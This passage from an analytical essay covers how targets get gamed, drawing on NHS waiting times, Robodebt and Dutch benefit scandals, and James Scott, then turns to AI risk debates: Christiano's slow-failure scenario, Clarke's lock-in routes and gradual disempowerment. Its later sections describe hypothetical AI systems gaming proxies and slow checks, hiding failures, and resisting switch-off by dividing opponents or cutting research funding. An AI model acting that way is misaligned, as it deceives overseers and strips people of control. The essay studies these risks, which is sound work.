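British family doctors faced milder incentives. From 2004 the NHS paid practices extra for meeting a long list of standards, such as controlling the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. Tim Doran and colleagues (2011), in the BMJ, compared 23 rewarded kinds of care with 19 unrewarded ones at 148 English practices. Both had been improving before the payments began. In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded kinds improved faster than before, and then progress levelled off. Unrewarded care kept to its earlier trend at first, but by 2006–07 it was significantly below that trend. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks predicts, though the earlier trend might not have continued without the payments.

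In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for some of the standards. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, followed 2,819 practices and found that recorded performance dropped immediately on all 12 studied standards that had lost their payments, but hardly changed on six that kept them. The largest drop, 62 percentage points, was in lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Much of that may be a drop in recording, since a doctor can give advice without ticking a box. But performance also fell, by smaller amounts, on standards measured by laboratory results, which enter the record automatically, so patients must have lost some care.

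### Current targets and removals from the list

In 2026 the English NHS is still working towards waiting-time limits that it used to meet. By March 2027, hospitals are supposed to deal with 82 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, and 70 per cent of people on the list for planned treatment should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. The government wants to raise the second figure to 92 per cent by March 2029. Public rankings returned in September 2025, when NHS England, which runs the service, began publishing league tables of hospital trusts. Trusts at the top get more freedom.

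The 18-week figure used to measure the waits of patients whom hospitals had treated. A hospital that operated on someone who had waited 30 weeks lowered its score, so it had a reason to leave that patient waiting. In 2012 the government added a target for people still on the list, and in 2015 it abolished the older targets. If 90 of the 100 people on a list are within the limit, the score now rises from 90 to 90.9 per cent whether the hospital treats one of the other ten or deletes that person's name.

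NHS England has asked hospitals to check their lists and remove people who no longer need treatment, and in 2025 it paid them for removals above their usual number. Such checks are necessary because lists collect duplicates and people who have died or gone elsewhere. But the removals make the total hard to interpret. The Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, pointed out in 2025 that the list had shrunk although more patients were joining it than hospitals were treating. Removals that hospitals do not report separately made up the difference. To find out how many were mistakes, someone would have to contact a random sample of the people removed, because the records are not a reliable guide. In 2014 government auditors checked 650 orthopaedic waits at seven trusts and found errors or missing evidence in more than half.

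### Which repairs worked

Changing the measure was the most effective way to reduce the gaming of ambulance times. England replaced the eight-minute target in 2017. Call handlers got more time to assess calls that were probably not life-threatening, and less urgent patients got their own targets, as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes. The main targets are now averages, so a response of eight minutes and one second counts almost the same as one of exactly eight minutes. If a patient with a suspected stroke or heart attack needs to go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that will take her there arrives, so sending a motorcycle first doesn't improve the recorded time. However, changing the measures could not increase the number of ambulances. In December 2022, the average response time for calls about suspected strokes and heart attacks was over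 an hour and a half, against a target of 18 minutes.

Audits exposed false figures, but the falsification continued unless somebody came back to check. Bevan and Hood complained of an "audit hole" because nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. In 2003, inspectors named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. Its control room, under new leaders, altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. English police recording improved more after its own scandal, when inspectors repeatedly checked the original records.

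A second measure helps most when it captures the purpose of the first. Bevan and Hamblin wanted ambulance services to report how often crews restarted a patient's heart, because faster responses would look suspicious if they revived nobody. Wales made this its main measure for cardiac arrests in July 2025, when it dropped its own eight-minute target. However, cardiac arrests are rare, so a failing service takes longer to show up in these figures than in its response times.

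It was right to abolish the 18-week targets that discouraged hospitals from treating the people who had waited longest, but abolition worked less well where a target had prompted useful care. Scotland ended its payments to family doctors for meeting quality standards in 2016. Within a year, recorded performance had fallen relative to England on 12 of the 16 standards that Morales and colleagues (2023) examined in the BMJ. England kept its four-hour limit in emergency departments but lowered the required share of patients to 95 per cent in 2010, and hospitals last reached that share in July 2015. Rising demand and tight budgets probably explain most of the decline, but patients now wait longer than they did when managers feared losing their jobs over missed targets.

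## Whether the disasters needed authoritarian power and a weak civil society

Waiting-time targets contributed to serious harm in some English hospitals, but not on the scale of the Soviet or Chinese famines. Scott explains such differences by arguing that a full disaster requires four things together: administrative ordering of nature and society, high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use all its coercive power, and a civil society too weak to resist.

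Scott considers the first two elements harmless alone. Registers and maps are ordinary tools of government, and high modernism could even encourage reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a later chapter of the book, he merges these two elements, leaving three instead of four. Both versions include coercion and weak resistance.

The four conditions explain how planners could impose a scheme, but Scott blames its failure on the neglect of métis. A democracy can therefore adopt a bad plan too. Scott claims that its citizens will usually stop the plan or force changes before it does the most harm.

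### Newspapers, elections and famine

Scott names three barriers to high modernism in liberal democracies. People believe in a private sphere that the state should leave alone, and they regard the economy as too complex for officials to manage in detail. The third and most important is a working system of representation. Here Scott relies on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that rulers do not go hungry and so need another reason to prevent famine. A free press tells them that people are starving, and elections make it risky to do nothing. Sen concluded that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine. India had famines until the last years of British rule but none on that scale after independence, while China had the Great Leap famine.

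Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) tested part of this argument by comparing Indian states over more than three decades. When harvests fell or floods damaged crops, state governments distributed more food and spent more on relief where more people read newspapers. The effect came mainly from newspapers in regional languages, which were more likely to report local shortages. States with many readers may differ in other ways, but the result fits Sen's mechanism well.

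Critics of Sen cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments, though in far smaller numbers than in China. Sen himself identified a more important limit, which is that democracy offers less protection against harm that is slow and widely spread. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more excess deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. Reporters can photograph a famine and voters can blame a minister for it, but chronic malnutrition is rarely news.

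In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell credits Scott with recognising democracy as a check on officials and a source of information. He thinks Scott never used this to explain how to keep the benefits of large states while limiting the damage.

### Dams and slum clearance in the United States

Scott's imaginary hall of fame for high modernists includes Lenin and Trotsky, but also the Americans McNamara, Robert Moses and David Lilienthal. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor region. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* recounts that under his leadership the TVA built a dozen dams and brought electricity to the seven states of the river's watershed. Its reservoirs also displaced about 15,000 families, who could argue about the price of their land but not refuse to sell.

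The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had lasting benefits. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) found that manufacturing employment in the region kept growing after the federal subsidies ended. Scott wrote a chapter on the TVA but cut it because the book was too long. The TVA would have been a good test of his claim because it was a large high-modernist project in a democracy.

The TVA did negotiate with organised citizens. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how it won local support by giving agricultural colleges and established farmers' organisations influence over its farm programme. These groups mostly represented better-off white landowners, so negotiation softened the plan for people who were already organised, while tenants and Black farmers had little say.

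Urban renewal followed a similar pattern. From 1949 the federal government paid cities to buy and clear areas they considered blighted, and by the mid-1960s cities had displaced roughly 300,000 families, a disproportionate number of them Black. Boston demolished most of its West End despite residents' protests. The sociologist Herbert Gans had lived there and found a functioning low-rent neighbourhood. In New York, Jane Jacobs and her neighbours defeated Moses's plan for an expressway across lower Manhattan. William Collins and Katharine Shester (2013) found that cities which participated more in urban renewal generally ended up with higher incomes and property values, but these city averages don't measure what the displaced families lost.

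The United States in Vietnam fits Scott's conditions even less neatly, because it was a democracy but Vietnamese villagers had no vote in its elections. Scott's third and fourth conditions, authoritarian power and a weak civil society, should therefore apply to the people a scheme affects, whatever rights other people have. This change makes his claim fit the cases better but also makes it harder to refute, because after any disaster someone can say that the victims must have lacked power.

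### Other explanations for official simplification

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gives a nearly opposite account of why officials rely on numbers. He argues that they adopt strict quantitative rules when they are weak and distrusted, because a rule protects them from accusations of favouritism. French state engineers in the nineteenth century, who had high status and secure positions, calculated costs and benefits but used their own judgement to decide what to build. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams in Congress against railways, power companies and rival agencies, so it turned cost-benefit analysis into a standard procedure.

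Porter's account fits police and hospital targets better than Scott's, because elected politicians wanted figures that would convince sceptical voters. The two accounts are compatible, since Porter explains why governments adopt measures and Scott explains how much damage governments can do with them. But if Porter is right, public scrutiny can make officials more dependent on whatever they can count, a risk Scott overlooks.

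In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong thinks Scott rediscovered an argument Friedrich Hayek made decades earlier. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that a central planner could never collect it. If so, a planning board would fail even if voters elected it. DeLong calls himself a social democrat and rejects much of Hayek's politics. He suspects that Scott distanced himself from Hayek because he feared seeming to endorse unregulated markets.

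Scott had tried to prevent this reading by writing that large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". DeLong found this unconvincing. He argued that growers bred tough, tasteless tomatoes for machine picking, but shoppers bought them by choice because they were cheap. He also argued that firms that ignore their workers' skills tend to lose business to firms that don't.

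Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replied that Scott has good reasons to disagree with Hayek but underplays them. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2010 debate on Scott's work, quotes Farrell's argument that long-distance trade depends on standard grades of goods, and that grading discards much of what local buyers and sellers know. Timothy Lee, a technology scholar, answered that all communication discards some information. He argued that competition between standards protects buyers in a market, because when one grower sells bad tomatoes, another has a reason to offer better ones.

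Scott replied in that debate that coercion is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the Dutch rulers of Batavia (now Jakarta) classified a varied group of people as Chinese and gave them separate courts, schools and police. After about sixty years, people identified with the category. Language is at the other extreme, since it is highly standardised although no academy can control how people speak. Markets can become more coercive over time. Scott compared dominant firms to pirates who seize a strait and charge tolls, because such firms use lobbying and wealth to turn uncertain profits into secure ones. This argument is stronger than the one in his book because it identifies when competition stops protecting people.

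Jacob Levy, a political theorist who admires Scott, wanted Scott to distinguish more clearly between market pressure and force. A high price for land pressures the owner to sell, but not in the way the army pressured American Indians.

Anthropologists objected that Scott focused too much on the state. Fernando Coronil, in *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), wanted the market examined as well. Tania Li, in *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005), pointed out that social reformers, scientists and charities also try to govern and improve people. James Ferguson observed that oil companies in Angola secure the small areas they need and largely ignore everyone else, without standardising the country. People may therefore also suffer because nobody powerful has a reason to count them.

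Life beyond the state's view can be oppressive too, because a society strong enough to resist its government can still leave its poorest members at the mercy of their neighbours. In Cato Unbound, DeLong gives the example of the sixth-century Roman emperor Justinian, who complained that landlords were hiring his soldiers for private use. One great landlord, Flavius Apion, was also one of the emperor's highest officials, and his tenants addressed him as slaves would.

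Seabright suspects that Scott favours traditional knowledge partly because it makes a better story, and so lets aesthetics distort his argument, as the planners he criticizes did. Scott had already partly answered this by conceding that local knowledge often goes with domination and exclusion, and by claiming only that formal plans cannot work without some local knowledge. Seabright also complains that Scott laments the failures of scientific farming and of Soviet collectivization as if they were equally bad. The four conditions are the best answer, because they give a reason to expect far worse harm from a state that can starve its critics than from a plant-breeding programme whose seeds farmers can refuse.

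### Unlawful debts in Australia and ruined parents in the Netherlands

Australia and the Netherlands have free elections, a free press and independent courts, yet both ran benefit systems that wrongly pursued large numbers of people for years.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a trial in 2015 and expanded in 2016. A computer compared each claimant's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the two disagreed, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the claimant's income for each fortnight, unless the claimant proved otherwise.

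Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight when she was claiming benefits. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

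Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system sent about that many letters a week. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

Officials had several chances to stop. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, officials reduced it to zero. Deanna Amato then brought a second case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying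 on averaging alone that month and later agreed to refund the money. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch affair lasted longer. From the mid-2000s the tax authority could make parents repay a full year's childcare benefit because of a small mistake. A parent who had received €8,000 but could not document a payment of €200 might have to repay the full €8,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that staff did not learn why the model had given an application a high score.

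Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but the government later recognised well over 30,000. Many lost homes or jobs, and some lost custody of their children. The model influenced whom officials investigated. But the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage, and it would have ruined parents who had made small mistakes even if the model had been perfectly accurate.

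Here too, warnings came early. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families, and Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly and should pay compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the whole system.

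Both affairs support Scott in one respect, since courts, reporters and legislators did end them, and neither came close to famine. But both governments wanted to save money and catch fraud, not carry out a utopian plan, so high modernism isn't necessary for serious harm. Elections also did little to correct the harm. Australia re-elected its government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and the Dutch prime minister's party came first in the election held two months after his cabinet resigned. The victims were a minority, many of them poor. Each received a separate demand, and many must have assumed the mistake was their own.

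### Leaving or challenging an AI system

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly, by leaving or by complaining. Correction is blocked when neither works, and an authoritarian state is only one possible cause.

The best reason for optimism about AI is that most people use it by choice. Lee cites the internet as an example of standardisation without coercion, which millions of organisations joined because they wanted what was on it. He argues that people adopt such standards only as far as they are useful, so the standards are poor tools for controlling anyone. Someone who dislikes an AI assistant can likewise try a competitor's or do the work herself. The farmers who rejected unsuitable seeds during the Green Revolution had this kind of freedom.

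The best case for pessimism is that people can adopt something voluntarily and later find it compulsory. In the same debate, the economist Donald Boudreaux points out that American lenders use Social Security numbers to identify borrowers. The government created the numbers for pensions and did not order lenders to use them, but he now has to give his whenever he wants new credit. If every large employer screened applicants with similar software, an applicant could not avoid it by applying elsewhere. People can also lose skills. Scott notes that they gladly forgot how to light a fire with flint once matches were cheap. This did little harm because matches are reliable and many firms make them. An office that has dismissed everyone who could decide a case without software is more vulnerable. Sam Clarke thinks this kind of dependence is one of five ways societies could become locked in to harmful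 AI systems.

AI could also remove a check that operates even under dictators. Governments have needed clerks, police and local officials to carry out their plans, and some of them deliberately delay. Scott thought forced resettlement in Tanzania was less destructive than it might have been because peasants evaded it and the state was weak. In Ukraine, party committees objected to Stalin's grain quotas, though he overruled them. Software that replaced such officials would not delay or refuse unless someone had designed it to. Its designers could make it refuse unlawful orders more consistently than frightened officials do, but their customer might be the government giving the orders.

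AI could make complaints harder to combine. Robodebt applied the same faulty arithmetic to everyone, so a concession in one woman's case undermined hundreds of thousands of other debts. A system that weighed each person's circumstances separately might make fewer mistakes, but the people it wronged would have no single rule to challenge. However, an auditor can test such a system in a way that isn't possible with a clerk, by running it on thousands of cases and changing one detail at a time.

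The optimistic case is therefore convincing for software whose users can judge the results and bear the consequences. It is much weaker where one organisation chooses the software and other people live with its decisions, as benefit claimants did in both countries. They could not take their claims to another government, so they had to rely on complaints for protection. An agency that uses AI for such decisions could keep enough trained staff to reconsider a case from the original documents, and suspend collection until they finish. The agency would spend some of the money that automation was supposed to save.

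## How the precedents entered the debate about AI, from 2019

The Australians who received false debt notices knew that something was wrong, even when nobody would listen to them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a future in which people might not be sure whether something is wrong. He compares the forces at work to corporate lobbying and to agents who neglect the people they are supposed to serve, but does not mention German forests or collective farms. His readers raised these precedents, first as an objection to his argument and later in support of it.

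Part I of the essay, on proxies, is the part that resembles the historical cases. Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and could cause a sudden collapse.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot work this way, because no quick result shows which advice was good. The adviser has to understand why the advice should help. Machine learning largely automates trial and error, and it can test far more strategies than any campaign team. Christiano therefore expects it to widen an existing gap between goals like these:

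| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to their knowledge |
| Raising reported satisfaction with life | Helping people to live well |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

People will try to use this power through proxies. Companies will use AI to raise profits, and police forces will use it to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. Eventually the best ways to improve these figures will be harmful, such as manipulating customers or hiding police failures. For a while people will notice, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complex, they will no longer be able to work out how to fix the proxies. They will hand that job to AI as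 well, and judge the fixes by some other easily measured result. They will then be much like the overseer in the model of corrected proxies who cannot see one of the goods. In the end, the many systems pursuing simple goals will resist any large fix.

There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will be getting richer for a time, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that he did not expect these systems to start by killing people. He thought developers could probably train an AI to act in ways that would look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after people had lost control, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for viewers to grasp. His median expectation was that researchers would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe,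 and he did not consider this the most likely future.

Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make matters worse, since organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure and a general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not be limited to what is easy to measure. He was describing current methods, which mostly try many things and do more of what works. His forecast therefore depends on developers continuing to use such methods without finding a way to overcome this limitation.

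### Dantzig's diet and the early objections

At the end of 2019 a critic answered Christiano with a story about the American mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the IBM 701 computer produced. The first one included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

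The critic thought this was typical of how people adopt new methods. They try a method on everything, quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Someone in 1950 could have worried that computers would make people forget love, honour and justice because these can't be calculated, but people went on valuing them. In the critic's view, anyone who expects AI to be different should explain why.

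The critic also saw no evidence that Christiano's scenario had begun, although companies already used a lot of machine learning and the trouble was supposed to appear gradually. Nor did the critic see why measurability should be the weakness that matters, since a pessimist could build a story of disaster on other limitations of machine learning. For example, it needed huge amounts of data, so it might advance microeconomics far more than macroeconomics, where a country has at most a few hundred figures for its national income. It was also poor at learning causes.

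One reader replied that the scenario applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, which has little precedent. This is a fair answer to the argument from history, but it makes the forecast hard to test early. The same reader expected deep learning to overcome its other limitations, and thought the ability it was most likely to lack was doing what people mean instead of what they measure. The reader cited disputes over biased algorithms as early evidence, arguing that nobody can measure fairness. That evidence is weak, because researchers can measure several kinds of fairness but disagree about which ones matter.

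Another reply was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. Dantzig could read the word "vinegar" and decline to drink it, whereas a system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone notices, and its mistakes may be less obvious. Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms were already changing their users was offered as evidence.

Dantzig's story also partly supports Christiano's argument. Removing vinegar and trying again was the kind of patching Christiano describes, and none of the patches worked. The experiment ended harmlessly because Dantzig still knew how to eat without a computer, whereas Christiano's scenario is dangerous largely because people might have no such alternative left.

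### Clarke's five routes to lock-in

In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Sam Clarke (2020) asked why people could not simply take back control. He identified five ways a bad arrangement could become permanent.

*Competition* puts anyone who stops alone at a disadvantage. A police chief who gives up cheap predictive software because it is biased may miss his crime targets and damage his career. *Regulatory capture* occurs when those who profit from the systems weaken the rules. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019. *Ambiguity* arises because the systems improve the figures that people would use to judge them, so critics can cite little except a vague sense that life could be better.

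*Dependence* makes stopping dangerous in itself. Clarke expects that if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to refute the research, but not switch off the power. If AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and nobody would be trained to take over from the AI.

The last route is *opposition* from the AI systems themselves, which usually score lower if they are switched off. A limited system that tries to minimise complaints to the police by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who do not complain. A more general one could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

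Clarke looked for these routes in three historical cases, including climate change and the shift to farming. Power companies kept burning fossil fuels because any company that stopped alone would lose business. Oil companies lobbied against climate laws, and scientists did not reach a consensus on the cause of warming until the 1990s. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, though researchers dispute the evidence from their bones. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and after some generations the farmers could no longer feed themselves by hunting.

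His third case is New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the Māori, who had been the only people in New Zealand a century earlier, had lost much of their say in its future.

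These cases show how people can get stuck, but they are less useful as examples of proxies. Only the climate case clearly involves an incomplete measure, since a power company's profits leave out the harm its emissions do. Nobody planned the spread of farming to improve a metric. The British in New Zealand had their own interests from the start, so they are a better precedent for the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay. Clarke also suggested that the police system CompStat may have made cities less safe, but the large fall in New York's crime makes this doubtful.

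Clarke called his historical evidence far from decisive and proposed looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. This would reduce the bias from picking failures. One candidate is England's eight-minute ambulance target, which the government eventually replaced.

### Whether people could use AI to undo the damage

Carl Shulman, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, doubted that the world could stay for long in the condition Christiano describes. He argued that if people had AI systems that mostly tried to do what they wanted, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, was more hopeful and expected that as AI improved, people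 would use it to strengthen their own reasoning.

A commenter called SoerenMind replied to Shulman that a partly reliable system might pursue the wrong goal in this task too. People could guard against that by checking its proposals, but SoerenMind argued that if they could do so, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. This goes a little too far, because checking a repair can be much easier than inventing it. An auditor, for example, can find false waiting times without knowing how to run a hospital. Shulman's remedy should work best for harms that leave evidence people can check, and worst for the subtle ones that worry Christiano most.

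The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the scenario needed far more evidence than half a blog post and Clarke's sequel. He argued that a police system could hide its failures from surveys only by planning broadly and over a long time, which a narrow program could not do. A system intelligent enough to do so should also be able to follow a vague instruction, as people do. He expected little pressure to hand over power, because large companies have ample cash and most public institutions hardly respond to measured results. English hospital managers, however, responded strongly when they could lose their jobs over a waiting-time target. Ngo later no longer fully endorsed this part of his critique, because he had read Christiano as describing only narrow systems under competitive pressure.

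Christiano replied that even if an AI system understands its task, its developers still choose it by trial and error, because they do not understand what it is doing. They can select for a result only if they can observe it. To train a system, developers need cheap, quick feedback, perhaps a rating of each answer. To decide whether to keep it in service, they can use slower and more expensive checks, such as whether a city is safer after a year. Ngo thought a system would not game the slow checks, because it had never trained on them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that also did well on the slow checks, which would lead systems to game those checks too.

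They also disagreed about what a system learns from being rewarded for following instructions. Ngo expected it to learn to follow instructions in general, while Christiano thought it might equally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The system would behave the same way in either case until it could earn a good rating without doing what the person wanted. AI assistants now follow loosely worded requests, as Ngo expected, but we can't tell from that alone which of the two they have learned.

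### Gradual disempowerment and normal technology

By 2025 the debate had moved beyond AI systems with badly chosen goals. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines do these jobs better, institutions lose that reason to serve them. The effects may reinforce each other, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Jan Kulveit had been fairly hopeful in the comments on Christiano's essay in 2019, where he suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals, which good proxies could capture.

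This argument is more closely connected to the history of governments than Christiano's. Stalin's officials could starve peasants, but the state still needed someone to grow the grain, and it eventually eased its demands. A government that needed neither their labour nor their taxes would have had less reason to relent.

Critics have questioned both the argument's starting point and its forecast. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) doubts the argument's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. The long delays in correcting benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands suggest that this ability was already weak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, though people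 could still become dependent on the systems they already had.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much more optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more of people's work consisting of controlling AI. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and becoming resilient to disasters. They argue that drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if the fear proved wrong.

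In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to readers who came round to their view because the language model GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their case rests on how slowly organisations adopt technology, so the strength or weakness of a single model is little evidence for or against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that superintelligent AI would bring changes that no ordinary technology has brought, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it is not evidence that they are wrong.

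### Speed, share of decisions, autonomy and inspection

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption in the most consequential fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano expected only one to five years between AI that doubles what people can produce and AI that makes their labour obsolete. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" disempowerment is gradual only compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover, so it might not take long by ordinary standards.

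Slow change is not always safer. Clarke observes that people may ignore a warning if the harm builds up slowly, as they did with climate change, but may have no time to act on it if the harm comes fast. On balance, he thinks speed is probably worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. Slow adoption also offers little protection from simple systems that a government can impose quickly, such as Robodebt, which needed only basic arithmetic.

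The share of decisions that people hand to AI matters because it determines what they can fall back on. Christiano asked Filan to imagine ten bad employees per person, doing almost all the important thinking. People who wanted to dismiss these employees would have nobody comparably efficient to hire, and the employees might control the means of replacing them. Christiano usually pictures the result as a rich man whose orders somehow never lead to anything and who cannot find out whom to blame. A hospital that uses AI for one task and keeps its doctors is in a much safer position.

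Autonomy also matters. A person who must approve each action can reject a bad plan, as Dantzig could with his computer's diets, but only if that person can recognize one. Dantzig needed no training to reject 500 gallons of vinegar, but an official who approves hundreds of risk scores a day without knowing the reasons for them adds very little protection.

Clarke and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether AI would be easier to inspect than the people it replaces. Clarke argued that people who tamper with figures tend to get caught because outsiders can understand human institutions, but that outsiders cannot easily see why a machine-learning system acts as it does. Shah answered that a researcher can examine the inside of an AI system far more easily than the inside of a human brain. He therefore thought replacing employees one by one would make little difference, though a single system that replaced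 a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter objected that a newspaper editor can at least explain why a story is on the front page, while no one can get such an explanation from Facebook's algorithm for the posts it chooses.

Clarke accepted much of Rohin Shah's point, but doubted that AI systems would replace employees one for one. A firm could copy its best system into every post, so it would not need the ranks and training that human organisations use to divide their work. Competition might also favour an arrangement that outsiders found harder to follow. Shah expected AI organisations to keep separate parts with separate jobs, but admitted that his argument was not strong.

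Neither kind of inspection did much to expose false crime figures, which came to light mainly through records that police commanders did not control. An AI system could be checked in the same way even if it is hard to understand, as long as the organisation that runs it does not produce all the records of its results.

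## Algorithms that change the people they predict

Independent records can expose a false figure, but they are less useful when people have changed to fit it. In the Philippines, colonial officials made the register of surnames accurate by enforcing it. American law schools changed to fit the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*, although the magazine had no authority over them. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) examines how the schools responded to the ranking, which combined measures such as entrance-test scores, graduates' employment and reputation into a single score.

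Because new students' test scores counted, schools moved money into scholarships for applicants who had done well on the test. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, where students' scores did not count at the time. Using part-time programmes this way was gaming, but the scholarships changed who studied at a school and who could afford to.

The ranking also helped produce the differences it reported. Many of the lawyers and academics who rated schools' reputations knew little about most of the schools and relied on earlier rankings. Applicants relied on them too. A school that dropped a few places through random error could therefore attract weaker applicants and receive lower ratings the next year, until its quality matched its new rank. Algorithms can also affect people through the choices of those who consult them.

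### Forecasts that alter their own results

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this process mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Machine-learning developers usually look for the model that makes the smallest average error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model. Write L(φ, θ) for the average error that model θ makes on the population that results from using model φ. Two definitions then replace the usual one:

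- θ is a *stable point* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′. No other model would do better on the population that θ has produced, so retraining changes nothing.
- θ is a *best point* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the population that it would itself produce.

Suppose a video service predicts how many hours a week people will watch, and promotes its videos more heavily when it expects them to watch more. Average viewing is 10 hours plus half the prediction. Before the service acts on any forecast, people watch 10 hours, so the first model predicts 10. They then watch 15. The retrained model predicts 15, and they watch 17.5. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20, where the forecast is exactly right (10 + 20/2 = 20) because people now watch twice as much as they would without it. An auditor comparing forecasts with viewing would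 find the largest errors at the start and almost none at the end, when the service has changed people's viewing most.

Retraining settles down in this example because a change in the prediction moves the outcome by only half as much. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point whenever

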